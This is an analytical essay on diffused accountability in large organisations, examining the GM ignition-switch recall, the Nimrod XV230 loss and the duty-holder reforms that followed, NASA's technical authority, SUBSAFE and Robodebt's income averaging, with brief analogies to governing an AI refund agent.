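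In March 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His firm interviewed more than 230 people in about 70 days and collected 41 million documents. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) is the fullest account of who knew what. But his firm, Jenner & Block, was GM's outside counsel (Insurance Journal, 2014). The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to him that he had constructed "what amounts to a corporate defense against criminal charges". Many of his findings are too damaging to GM for the report to be only a corporate defense, but the group's complaints about what he left out are harder to dismiss.

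### How a loose key could disable the airbags

A spring and a small plunger inside the switch hold the key in the Run position. Moving the key out of Run was supposed to take a turning force of 20 newton-centimetres, give or take 5, which is roughly the twist from a two-kilogram weight hanging one centimetre from the centre of the lock. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, gave the required force in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the transcript of a June 2014 hearing. McSwain Engineering (2014) measured a switch from a 2005 Cobalt at 9.24 newton-centimetres, less than half the specified 20. A heavy key ring, a pothole or the driver's knee could turn the key to Accessory while the car was moving.

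The engine then cut out, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. To restart it, the driver had to shift into neutral or park, which few people would think of in traffic. Turning the key to Accessory also disabled the airbags, because GM had designed them not to go off in parked cars, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. A slipped key could therefore make a driver lose control and then leave them without an airbag when they hit a tree. The key disabled the airbags only if it moved before the car's sensors detected the impact.

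The *Consent Order* (2014), GM's settlement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 2,190,934 recalled cars in the United States. About 824,000 of them were later models that GM added because repair shops might have fitted them with the old switch. Barra gave the worldwide total as just over 2.6 million.

In June 2014 GM knew of 13 deaths. It eventually paid compensation for 124, according to a reposted encyclopedia article, *Anton valukas gm report earnings*. One likely reason for the gap is that GM's list covered only deaths in which an airbag had failed to deploy. At the House hearing, a congressman pointed out that the list included one victim of a crash but left out the other, who had been sitting in the back.

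### 2002 to 2005: a fault filed as an inconvenience

Ray DeGiorgio, GM's engineer for the switch, approved it in 2002 although it fell far short of the specification. He did so alone, according to Valukas's Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), and the people who later investigated the Cobalt did not know about his decision until 2013. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objects that Valukas interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use a short plunger instead of a longer, safer one. His account therefore explains GM's failure to replace the weak switch much better than its original choice of that switch.

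Cobalts began stalling almost as soon as they were on the road. In 2005 a GM engineer on a test drive hit the key with his knee and shut off the engine, and the company recorded this as an annoyance. On 28 February 2005 GM sent its dealers, but not its customers, a notice that the engine could stall because the ignition switch took too little force to turn. The notice suggested that drivers take unessential items off their key chains. GM had therefore identified the mechanical cause in writing nine years before the recall, but it misjudged the consequences of a stall.

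Two committees then considered changes to the car. GM staffed one of them, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, with engineers from different vehicle systems so that they would notice when a fault in one system affected another. Software companies set up change approval boards for a similar reason. The engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to Accessory switched the airbags off. The committee was meant to catch this kind of connection, but it did not correct them.

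A presentation on 1 March 2005 listed two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. Engineers also considered moving the switch on the steering column. DeGiorgio rejected changes to the ignition cylinder because the switch was already "very fragile", according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014). An exhibit list from the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) records that GM closed one file on drivers' knees hitting the key because no solution made an acceptable business case. GM eventually adopted an interim measure, a key with a hole instead of a slot, which gave a swinging key ring less leverage.

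GM's classification of the fault helps explain these decisions. Its engineers, investigators and lawyers treated the stalls as a matter of customer satisfaction because they believed that people could still steer a stalled car, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Valukas told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that GM staff regarded the problem as one of convenience until about 2009.

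Because GM classified the fault as an inconvenience, it went to committees that weighed improvements against their cost rather than to the people who decided on safety recalls, where it belonged. The classification also mattered legally, because a US carmaker must notify the regulator within five working days of deciding that a defect is related to safety, but has no such deadline for an inconvenience.

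GM did spend money on the same car when a problem had a different label. GM training slides from January 2008, reproduced in a NHTSA exhibit, describe 122,000 Cobalt coupes whose roof lining might not have absorbed enough energy in a crash to meet a federal standard. GM classed this as noncompliance and added padding to each car, at an estimated cost of $8.9 million, or about $73 a car. The stronger ignition switch that GM later put into new cars added 90 cents to the cost of parts, though replacing switches in cars already sold would have cost more.

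Valukas concluded that GM considered cost because the stalls had been misclassified as an inconvenience, so nobody thought safety was at stake. But he could not rule out that GM's general cost-cutting had also contributed, according to Boosting Learning's *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014). Barra stressed Valukas's finding that no employee had traded safety for cost. Both can be true, because engineers who had called the stalls an inconvenience could reject a fix as too expensive without feeling that they were trading safety for cost.

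The Center for Auto Safety disputes that this was an innocent error. It points out that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had already lost a court case over whether loss of power on the road was a safety defect. If the Center is right, some people at GM must have known that stalling should be classified as a safety defect. The cause could have been structural secrecy, in which the lawyers' knowledge never reached the engineers, or deliberate concealment. Valukas testified that he had found nobody who deliberately hid a fact they believed concerned safety.

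At least one employee classified the problem correctly without any special knowledge. In October 2005 she was driving a new Chevrolet Impala home from work at 45 miles an hour when she hit a pothole and the engine died, and another car had to swerve around her. She emailed colleagues that this was a serious safety problem, asked them to consider a stronger switch and added, "I am thinking big recall." GM recalled that model in June 2014.

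The fraud team could miss the refund agent's store credits in a similar way, because the retailer had classed them as apologies rather than payments.

### 2006: a new switch under the old number

DeGiorgio fixed much of the problem but told almost nobody. Late in 2005 he discussed a stronger spring and plunger with Delphi, which made the switch. He approved the new design in April 2006, and production began sometime after 26 June, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. The new switch still fell below the specification, but reports of airbags failing to deploy dropped sharply in the cars that had it.

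GM's rules called for a new part number whenever a change affected a part's fit, form or function, but DeGiorgio kept the old number. He later told Valukas's team that he should have changed it but did not explain why he had not.

The old number hid the change and also gave investigators a reason to rule out the true cause. They could see that the crash data differed markedly before and after the 2008 model year. The records showed the same switch in all the cars, so if the switch was to blame, the later cars should have had the same trouble. In 2009 a safety engineer asked DeGiorgio directly whether the switch had changed, and he answered that nothing had changed that would affect the problem (Fortune, 2014). Valukas counted four occasions when colleagues asked DeGiorgio about a change and he denied it.

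An organization could do the same with an AI agent by rewriting its instructions or widening its permissions without changing its version number. Anyone comparing complaints from before and after the change would wrongly assume the agent had stayed the same.

### 2007 to 2014: crashes in one file, the switch in another

In 2006, GM's lawyers began to see claims from crashes that involved the switch. According to ACC Docket, the company had separate groups of lawyers for safety and product liability, and both sent members to the committees that decided whether to settle. A settlement resolved the claim without fixing the switch. Valukas found no evidence that the lawyers had settled cases to conceal the defect, but he heard only one side because none of the families' lawyers he invited to talk replied.

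By 2007 GM knew that airbags were failing to deploy in Cobalts. One witness recalled that the engineers who assessed crashes in the field passed the matter to the product investigations group that April. Documents show that Eric Buddrius, an engineer in that group, was working on it and was due to present it in May. When Valukas's team asked him about it, he did not remember being involved.

GM already had the answer in a report by a Wisconsin state trooper, who had investigated a fatal crash and connected the ignition switch with the airbags. A congressman said at the House hearing that the report was in GM's legal files for about six years and that only a legal assistant opened it in that time. Valukas testified that GM's investigators eventually got such reports from outsiders and did not know that the company had some of the information in its own files.

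The regulator missed the connection too. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014), House staff found that NHTSA had the trooper's report and a crash investigation it had commissioned, and concluded that the agency had enough information to identify a possible defect in 2007. They also blamed NHTSA employees for not keeping up with changes in vehicle safety systems. This matters to the case for a separate authority because independence from GM did not help a regulator that understood airbags no better than GM's engineers did.

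By 2011 GM had recognized a pattern of airbag failures and suspected the switch. Its outside lawyers warned that a court might award punitive damages because the company had done nothing for so long. Yet when one investigator received the case, nobody gave him a deadline or told him it was urgent, and he queued it with his other work. In 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked why GM had not issued a recall, according to Cooley's *DealBook Column Addresses Role of Counsel*.

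The family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt in Georgia, sued GM, and their expert took apart and compared an early switch and a later one. By April 2013 GM knew there were two designs, but its own outside expert took until about October to confirm this. GM's decision-makers met in December without all the information and did not order a recall until the end of January 2014.

### Agreement without a decision

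NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that the switch passed through an "astonishing number of committees". He wrote that he could not establish who had made the decisions, and he blamed "a troubling disavowal of responsibility made possible by a proliferation of committees". Employees spoke of the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Barra herself described the nod to Valukas. They also spoke of the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point outwards at others.

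GM closed an investigation into the Cobalt in 2005, and Valukas tried to find out who made that decision. There were no notes of the meeting, and everyone who attended said that someone else was responsible. Employees did not take notes at safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers did not want them to, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Without a record, nobody had to defend the decision, and later investigators could not see what the attendees had assumed.

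GM also discouraged plain language. The 2008 training slides listed words for engineers to avoid, including "safety", "defect", "problem" and "dangerous". Engineers were to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The slides gave "This is a safety and security issue" as an example of a comment that does not help to solve problems, although the Impala driver had correctly made much the same comment in the 2005 email.

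This training came three years after GM misclassified the Cobalt, so it can't explain the original error. It would have made the error harder to correct, because an engineer who wanted to reclassify the fault as a safety issue would have had to use a word on the list. Yet the same slides listed failure to recognize the "buds of problems" as a recurring reason for recalls.

### Would one owner have helped?

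A person solely responsible for the Cobalt's stalls could not have passed that responsibility to a colleague in 2005. That person would have had to sign the decision to close the investigation and still answer for it in 2007, when the airbag reports arrived. As at Hixon, two pieces of information needed to reach the same person, in this case the dealer notice's description of the slipping key and the trooper's report on the airbags. General Motors (2014) later told Congress that different people had supplied the answers to its questions because no one person had been involved in all the events.

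But an owner appointed in 2005 would have inherited the wrong classification. The same engineers would have advised that a stalled car was still safe to steer, and the owner would have had to decide only whether a better key was worth the money. The owner might well have signed the closure in good faith. A signature can also make a decision harder to reopen, because the signer has a reputation to protect. Valukas found that people at GM already treated past decisions as settled.

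GM did have something close to an owner of the switch. DeGiorgio approved the weak design, resisted proposals to alter the ignition, improved the switch privately and then told colleagues that nothing had changed. He controlled the part so fully that GM's safety investigators depended on his word. A supporter of single ownership could fairly reply that he owned only a component and that nobody had made him answer for its effect on the rest of the car. Even so, his case shows that an owner needs someone else who can check the facts, which GM could have done at any time by taking two switches apart.

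The owner would also have needed protection. Steven Oakley, whom Valukas interviewed about the dealer notice, said he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so.

An owner would therefore probably have made little difference in 2005. The case for having one is much stronger from 2007 onwards, because the company had the necessary facts and mainly lacked someone to collect them and set a deadline. To do that, the owner would have needed the crash reports and legal claims as well as the engineering files.

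### What GM changed

GM dismissed 15 employees and disciplined five others. It appointed a vice president for global vehicle safety, Jeff Boyer, assigned him a senior lawyer to help departments share information, and added 35 safety investigators. A new group began testing how parts interact in the whole car. Barra told Congress that the company now treated a stall caused by a defect as a safety issue. She also accepted Valukas's recommendations that GM close a problem file without action only if named individuals signed off, and that it never close a safety file because of a weak business case.

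In its settlement with NHTSA, GM admitted that it had failed to report the defect on time and paid $35 million, the maximum penalty. It agreed to reduce the number of steps before a recall decision and not to delay the decision while it looked for the exact cause or a remedy. It also agreed to disown parts of the 2008 advice on wording.

The settlement provided for one evaluation of these changes, in which GM and NHTSA would work through hypothetical cases together within 120 days. NHTSA could ask for more exercises. Neither had to publish the results, and hypothetical cases can't show whether real warnings are now passed on faster. GM's 44 recalls in the first half of 2014 are not good evidence either, because the company was under intense public scrutiny and searching its old files for faults. Valukas also did not check whether other engineers had changed parts without changing the part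 number. Mark Reuss, then GM's head of product development, confirmed this in WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain*, and the company could not rule out other cases.

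## The loss of Nimrod XV230 and the named duty holder

Four years before GM's recall, Britain's Ministry of Defence applied named sign-off much more strictly. It made named officers personally accountable in law for the risk to life in military flying and required them to stop flights they could not show to be acceptably safe. It also set up a regulator to check on them. The ministry acted because a Royal Air Force Nimrod, serial number XV230, had caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard.

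Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for two years at the defence secretary's request and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). An RAF board of inquiry had already identified the probable physical causes. Haddon-Cave also wanted to know why a formal assessment of the aircraft's hazards, completed by 2005, had missed those causes.

### Fuel and a hot pipe

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On its last flight it was supporting NATO and Afghan troops in Helmand and refuelled in the air. Within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from further aft. The camera operator soon reported flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw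 the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. Haddon-Cave (2013) explained in a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire. They could not reach that part of the lower fuselage, and it had no automatic system to put the fire out.

The fire began in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment on the starboard side. A duct carrying air from the engines at about 400 degrees ran through the bay. Some of the ducting had no insulation, and elsewhere the insulation had gaps. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most probably came from an overflow during refuelling. A valve just forward of the bay could release fuel from another tank, and that fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals.

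*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's review, attributes this arrangement to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. In about 1979, British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning unit, which drew hot air through the duct for much of each flight. In about 1989, British Aerospace fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, which left the aircraft with a very hot pipe behind a valve that could spill fuel. These conditions lay dormant for another 17 years.

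The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, describes the accident in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. The manual gives at least even odds that nothing on the aircraft broke, that the valve and duct both worked as designed, and that the ground staff had maintained the aircraft correctly and the crew had flown it correctly.

The physical evidence was thin, because enemy forces were nearby and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The board of inquiry gave equal weight to an overflow and to a leak from a fuel coupling, while Haddon-Cave thought the coroner's conclusion unrealistic. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes the manufacturer, BAE Systems, as saying that the cause "will never finally be determined". This uncertainty matters less because Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct lit the fuel, and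 a competent hazard assessment should have covered the possibility of fuel from any source reaching the duct.

The same kind of duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call".

### A safety case in three hands

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. From September 2002, regulations required one for every type of military aircraft. The people preparing it had to identify the hazards that could cause a catastrophe, judge how serious and how likely each was, and show what kept the risk acceptable.

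Three organizations shared the work on the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems identified and assessed the hazards in the first two phases. In the third, the ministry's Nimrod project team, which was the customer, dealt with whatever BAE had left outstanding. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The arrangement was sensible in principle, because the company that knew the design was to do the analysis and two other bodies were to check it.

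BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that work on them remained, and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. Many of the open entries had only a vague recommendation that somebody should do further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task properly, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much was outstanding.

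The project team could have found this out by reading BAE's reports carefully. It had left a relatively junior person to manage the task without adequate supervision, and it signed off BAE's work. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, then gave its approval without reading any of the reports. It had never clarified its role as adviser.

Each organization therefore had a reason to think another was providing the real check. The ministry's staff assumed they could relax once the original manufacturer had the job, and QinetiQ's signature made BAE's work look independently verified. BAE may have expected the customer to query anything unsatisfactory. All three also started by assuming the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Three checks that rest on the same assumption give much less protection than three independent ones, because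 an error in that assumption gets past all of them.

The project team then had to classify the hazards that BAE had left over. It classified H73 as "Tolerable". The safety case described the danger area as having a system to detect and suppress fire, but it had none. It also described the duct as in use only during engine start. Leaks from fuel couplings were supposed to occur once in a million flying hours, but the fleet had about 30 a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had one a fortnight by 2006.

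People at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, could have corrected some of this in an afternoon, because the crews used the duct's hot air in flight and the mechanics repaired the leaks. But operators at Kinloss did not know that the safety case existed, and it could be accessed in full only from one computer terminal at BAE's site in Chadderton. As at Hixon, the relevant facts were in different places, and the procedure for collecting them left out the people who knew them.

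Haddon-Cave's claim that a proper safety case would have prevented the loss is probably too confident. A good assessment would have identified the fire risk, but somebody would still have had to pay to modify old aircraft due for retirement, or restrict air-to-air refuelling during a war. GM identified its loose switch in writing and still took nine years to recall the cars. It is safer to conclude that the safety case was the best opportunity to find the danger, and that nobody in authority could deal with H73 properly while it was recorded as tolerable.

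### A named leader with two jobs

The accident happened even though the Nimrod had a person responsible for its airworthiness. The ministry delegated that responsibility by formal letter down a chain of people that included Group Captain George Baber, the leader of the project team. Haddon-Cave named Baber among eight people at the three organizations who bore primary responsibility for the failed safety case.

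Baber also had to save money. The organization above him, which supplied and maintained equipment for all three services, had a target to cut costs by 20% in five years. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how reorganizations removed older protections during the same period. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits. It also removed the two-star level of airworthiness responsibility between Baber and his superiors, and he told the review that he had felt "abandoned". Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demand for Nimrods, and delays to their replacement kept the old aircraft flying.

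The chapter also quotes a former senior officer, who said that an ambitious officer needed to be on top of airworthiness in the late 1990s, but on top of the budget by 2004. A review team had warned in July 1998 that the Nimrod force was trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot". In notes of a meeting two months later, the team's concerns were dismissed as uninformed, "crew-room level" comment. These concerns came from the RAF's own flight safety inspectors, unlike the complaints in Turner's theory, which come from outsiders.

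A single owner who is supposed to balance conflicting objectives from different departments is likely to favour whatever their superiors can measure. Baber had that job, and Haddon-Cave found that he gave too much attention to the savings. His superiors had a figure for the savings but had dismantled most of the means by which they might have noticed the safety work slipping. Haddon-Cave thought the cuts helped to explain Baber's personal failures but did not excuse them.

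### What a duty holder may stop

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. He asked the ministry to identify duty holders at three levels and to make their responsibility for airworthiness clear and separate from their other work. The current rule, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* (November 2024 version), makes each duty holder personally and legally accountable for keeping the risk to life in a defined area of flying tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, that phrase means that the effort and expense of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

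The head of each service is automatically its senior duty holder and appoints the others by name. Operating duty holders are two-star officers, such as air vice-marshals, who own the safety case for each type of aircraft under them. Delivery duty holders are usually air station commanders. Candidates must have experience of supervising flying, and the regulator must endorse them. They then formally accept the responsibility, so nobody can acquire it through a change to an organization chart.

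A duty holder must stop routine flying if a risk is not "demonstrably" both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. That word puts the burden of proof on the people who want to fly. Under this rule, an officer who received a safety case with 40% of its hazards open would have had trouble defending another flight, even if nobody had shown the aircraft to be dangerous.

Risks pass from the delivery duty holder to the operating duty holder, then to the head of the service and finally to the defence secretary. Each officer in the chain has a right of direct access to the one above. Ordinary commanders still decide what missions the aircraft fly, but they may not direct or try to influence a duty holder's safety decisions. The chain of command and the chain of duty holders run side by side and can include the same people. The regulator believes this creates a useful tension between safety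 and getting the work done.

The rule also covers money. Suppose a support organization wants to cut spending on spare parts and the operating duty holder thinks the cut will make an aircraft unsafe. The duty holder records an objection, which planners must keep visible, including to the regulator, for as long as it stands. Only a named official of at least two-star rank, or the civilian equivalent, can overrule it in the annual budget. Even then, the duty holder does not have to accept the risk and can stop the flights. In Baber's time, the people setting savings targets did not have to put their names to the consequences for a particular aircraft.

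The largest exception is for military operations. A commander may send aircraft beyond the duty holder's limits when an operation demands it, but then takes on the risk and must justify the decision afterwards. The regulator regards 72 hours as the longest reasonable period in all but the most exceptional circumstances. A duty holder who disagrees can appeal up the command chain, as far as the Chief of the Defence Staff. XV230 was flying an operational mission, so a duty holder who had restricted its refuelling might have been overridden in this way, but a named commander would then have had to accept the fire risk knowingly.

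Duty holders also answer for things they do not fully control. In 2015 the regulator amended the rule to put more weight on safe operation because duty holders had no authority over the standards of airworthiness and maintenance work, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Notification of Authorized Amendment (MAA-NAA-15/26)* (2015). The 2024 version nevertheless makes them accountable for maintenance and for keeping aircraft airworthy, though a footnote limits their part to oversight where an approved military organization does the maintenance. A rule that covered only what duty holders control would again leave some work with no one clearly responsible for it, but a rule that covers everything makes them rely on work that other people do.

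### What the regulator does, and how well the system has worked

The Military Aviation Authority began work on 1 April 2010, under a three-star officer. It writes the safety rules for all military flying, audits the duty holders, collects incident reports and can order immediate action on an airworthiness problem. An engineer in an airworthiness post can contact it without going through the chain of command. The risk of flying stays with the duty holder, not the regulator.

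The regulator's independence has limits. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, a 2012 outside assessment by the MAA External Audit Panel, describes some of them. The regulator is part of the ministry whose flying it regulates, and its head reports to the ministry's senior civil servant. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator's money and staff ring-fenced, but the ministry made it compete for them in the ordinary planning process. The panel found that the regulator had never reached full staffing.

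The 2012 panel was mostly favourable. The duty holders were in place and understood that their job concerned risk to life. But the regulator acknowledged that it still had to clarify where their responsibilities ended and those of the supporting organizations began. The team that handled incident reports had been too busy to make full use of them.

A second panel visited in November 2014. It judged the regulator effective and found that the ministry had implemented the review's recommendations as intended (MAA External Audit Panel, 2017). The 2017 panel, which carried out the third audit, had nine members from military and civilian bodies, including the Civil Aviation Authority and the Health and Safety Executive. The regulator's own director invited the panel, which spent five days on the work.

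These audits are good evidence that the ministry made the changes it had promised, but much weaker evidence that flying became safer. A panel can confirm that an officer holds a letter of appointment without knowing whether the officer would ground a squadron. Haddon-Cave's praise for the new regulator in 2013 is not independent evidence, because he had recommended creating it.

The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases is more revealing because it criticises the regulator's own field. The regulator had found that people often did not understand what a good safety case was. Many safety cases were still collections of evidence with no clear argument connecting it, and equipment teams, rather than the people flying the aircraft, had often led the work. The regulator commissioned a study of the problem, which reported in October 2016, more than six years after the new system began.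 Making a named operator responsible for the safety case had evidently not ensured that it included the operator's knowledge.

A stronger test would be to examine accidents since 2010 and check whether a duty holder had known about the risk beforehand. Two kinds of bad outcome are possible even when a duty holder follows the rules. The duty holder may study a risk, sincerely judge it tolerable and be wrong. Or they may request a modification but keep the aircraft flying until it is funded, because they judge temporary precautions to be good enough. In either case, investigators could at least establish who accepted the risk and why, which Valukas often could not do at GM. They might also find that other people stopped questioning the risk once the duty holder had signed for it.

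### A separate technical authority for NASA

Haddon-Cave listed 12 similarities between the losses of XV230 and the space shuttle *Columbia*, including staff cuts, reliance on contractors and optimism that grew with each success. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) nevertheless recommended a different kind of remedy. It proposed moving certain technical decisions from the people running the shuttle programme to engineers outside it.

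Under the recommendation, as published by Spaceflight Now, the new authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards. It alone could grant waivers, which are permission to fly even though something does not meet a standard. It would also analyse how hazards in different parts of the shuttle might combine, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

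The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. GM's misclassified stalls show how much can depend on that decision. If a programme can reclassify an awkward event as normal, it may never have to ask anyone for a waiver. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, told the aviation journalist Graham Warwick that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had reason to distrust milder measures. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, an earlier commission had criticized what it called NASA's "silent safety" system, which lacked staff, independence and authority. The board recounted that its members had expected to find a vigorous safety organization by 2003, but found that shuttle managers were overconfident and relied on layers of cumbersome regulations.

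A duty holder belongs to the service that wants the aircraft in the air, so he or she understands the consequences of cancelling a flight but also feels pressure not to cancel it. A technical authority has no launch schedule to meet, so it can refuse a waiver more easily. However, it may know less about daily practice, and managers may start to think of safety as another office's job. In the Nimrod safety case, QinetiQ was formally independent of the manufacturer and the project team, but its independence provided no safeguard because it had not read the reports.

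### SUBSAFE and its record

The US Navy already had a separate technical authority of this kind in its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. On 10 April 1963 USS *Thresher* sank during deep-diving tests off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. According to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), the sinking probably began when a seawater pipe burst and flooded the engine room. The Navy created SUBSAFE two months later.

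The programme aims only to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover if it does not (Eccles, 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy*). The Navy must approve records of a submarine's design, materials, construction and testing before certifying it. According to NAVSEA, these records are kept for the life of the submarine and can trace a metal back to the quarry it came from.

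One senior officer is the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. In October 2003 that was Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who explained the programme to the House Science Committee in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), two months after the *Columbia* report came out. A different official runs the attack submarine programme, so the person who has to deliver the boats does not control the requirements they must meet.

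No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has ever been lost. From the start of the First World War to 1963, the United States lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only the USS *Scorpion*, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified and sank for unknown reasons, according to NAVSEA.

A drop of this size is unlikely to be chance, and SUBSAFE almost certainly caused some of it. It is much harder to say which part of SUBSAFE was responsible. After *Thresher*, the Navy reviewed its designs and specifications and tightened its control of materials, testing and documents as parts of one programme. Every certified submarine has had all of these, so comparing boats cannot distinguish the effect of a separate technical authority from the effect of excellent records. The figures before 1963 also include decades of older and very different submarines, which may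 have been more dangerous for reasons that SUBSAFE did not affect.

SUBSAFE's hazard is also unusually easy to define. Engineers can list the pipes and valves that keep the sea out, and test them. The shuttle's managers had a harder job because they first had to recognize that a piece of foam was dangerous. An organization that copies SUBSAFE's separate authority without a comparable list may end up with a powerful office whose staff do not know what to inspect.

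The Navy also holds a ceremony every year to keep the memory of *Thresher* alive. Sullivan has warned that a long period without accidents makes people complacent, and that complacency leads to the next accident. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying made three organizations complacent at once.

### Answering, knowing and stopping

A remedy for divided responsibility can give someone accountability for the result, the information to judge it, or the power to stop the work. These are easy to confuse because a good manager in a small firm has all three. In a large organization they are often divided among different people, and a reform that supplies one may leave the others unchanged.

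Baber was responsible for the Nimrod project team in 2005. BAE's assessors knew how many hazards were open, and the crews at Kinloss knew how the duct really worked. Anyone who could ground the fleet had a signed safety case describing the aircraft as safe. The AWACS command officer could stop an attack but lacked the information. Ray DeGiorgio, who had the information at GM, was not responsible for the whole car.

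The duty holder system is strongest on accountability and the power to stop flights, because the officer who will be accountable for a death is also the one who must halt them. The officer relies on engineers, contractors and the safety case for information. The ministry could assign titles and powers by regulation, but years later its regulator was still finding poorly understood safety cases. NASA's proposed authority would have had both technical knowledge and the power to refuse a launch, while the programme's managers remained accountable for the mission. A reviewer in QinetiQ's position has access to the information but can't stop anything, and may not look at it if nobody expects an answer.

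The online retailer could name its head of customer service as the refund agent's owner in a one-line email. She would then be accountable for the £180 in store credit, but she still could not see the fraud team's hold, and she might need a technician in another department to withdraw the agent's permission to issue credit. For the appointment to be effective, the retailer would have to show her the agent's full record of actions beside the fraud team's list of frozen accounts, and let her switch off store credit herself.

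## Robodebt: one automated system, two departments

Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used software to claim back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The software did most of the work itself, whereas at GM and in the Nimrod safety case people passed work from one office to another. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits and recovered overpayments, wrote the software's rules. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and law on benefits.

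Catherine Holmes, a retired judge, led a Royal Commission into the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview of her findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated the conduct of six people and examined 39 witnesses in private. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), quotes the two departments' emails almost hour by hour, so readers can see who knew what.

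### How averaging created a debt

Australian law sets benefits fortnight by fortnight, so that people get the most help when they earn the least. But the tax office's figures showed only what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a financial year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Officials called this income averaging or smoothing.

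A simplified example with invented rates shows the problem. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $1,560 a fortnight for ten fortnights and claims no benefit. Her job then ends, and for the other 16 fortnights of the year she truthfully reports no earnings and receives the full benefit, a total of $8,000.

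Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $15,600 that year. The software divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned $600 in every fortnight, including the 16 when she had no job. Earning $600 would reduce her fortnightly payment by $250, half of the $500 above the threshold. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $250 in each of the 16 fortnights, or $4,000. With the 10% penalty that DHS could add, she gets a bill for $4,400, although she owes nothing.

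The software used her correct total income but assigned it to the wrong fortnights. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have averaged only over those ten fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, and exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week. According to ANU Reporter, social policy professor Peter Whiteford analysed DSS data for the Royal Commission and found that almost nobody with earnings earned a completely stable amount. Averaging could also understate a real debt, but when DHS tried it on old records, it increased the debts by 13%.

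### What each department wanted

DHS's records differed from the tax office's in 866,857 cases over three financial years, and its compliance officers could review about 20,000 a year. At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken more than 40 years. To review a case, an officer would check the file, contact the person and, if that did not explain the difference, require the employer to supply details. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often when the person agreed that it matched what they had earned.

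In January 2015, DHS estimated that an automated version would recover $1.2 billion. It assumed that a mismatch between two sets of records usually meant a debt. It also did not account for the reviews that officers had already done, which had started with the most suspicious files and had probably recovered most of the money.

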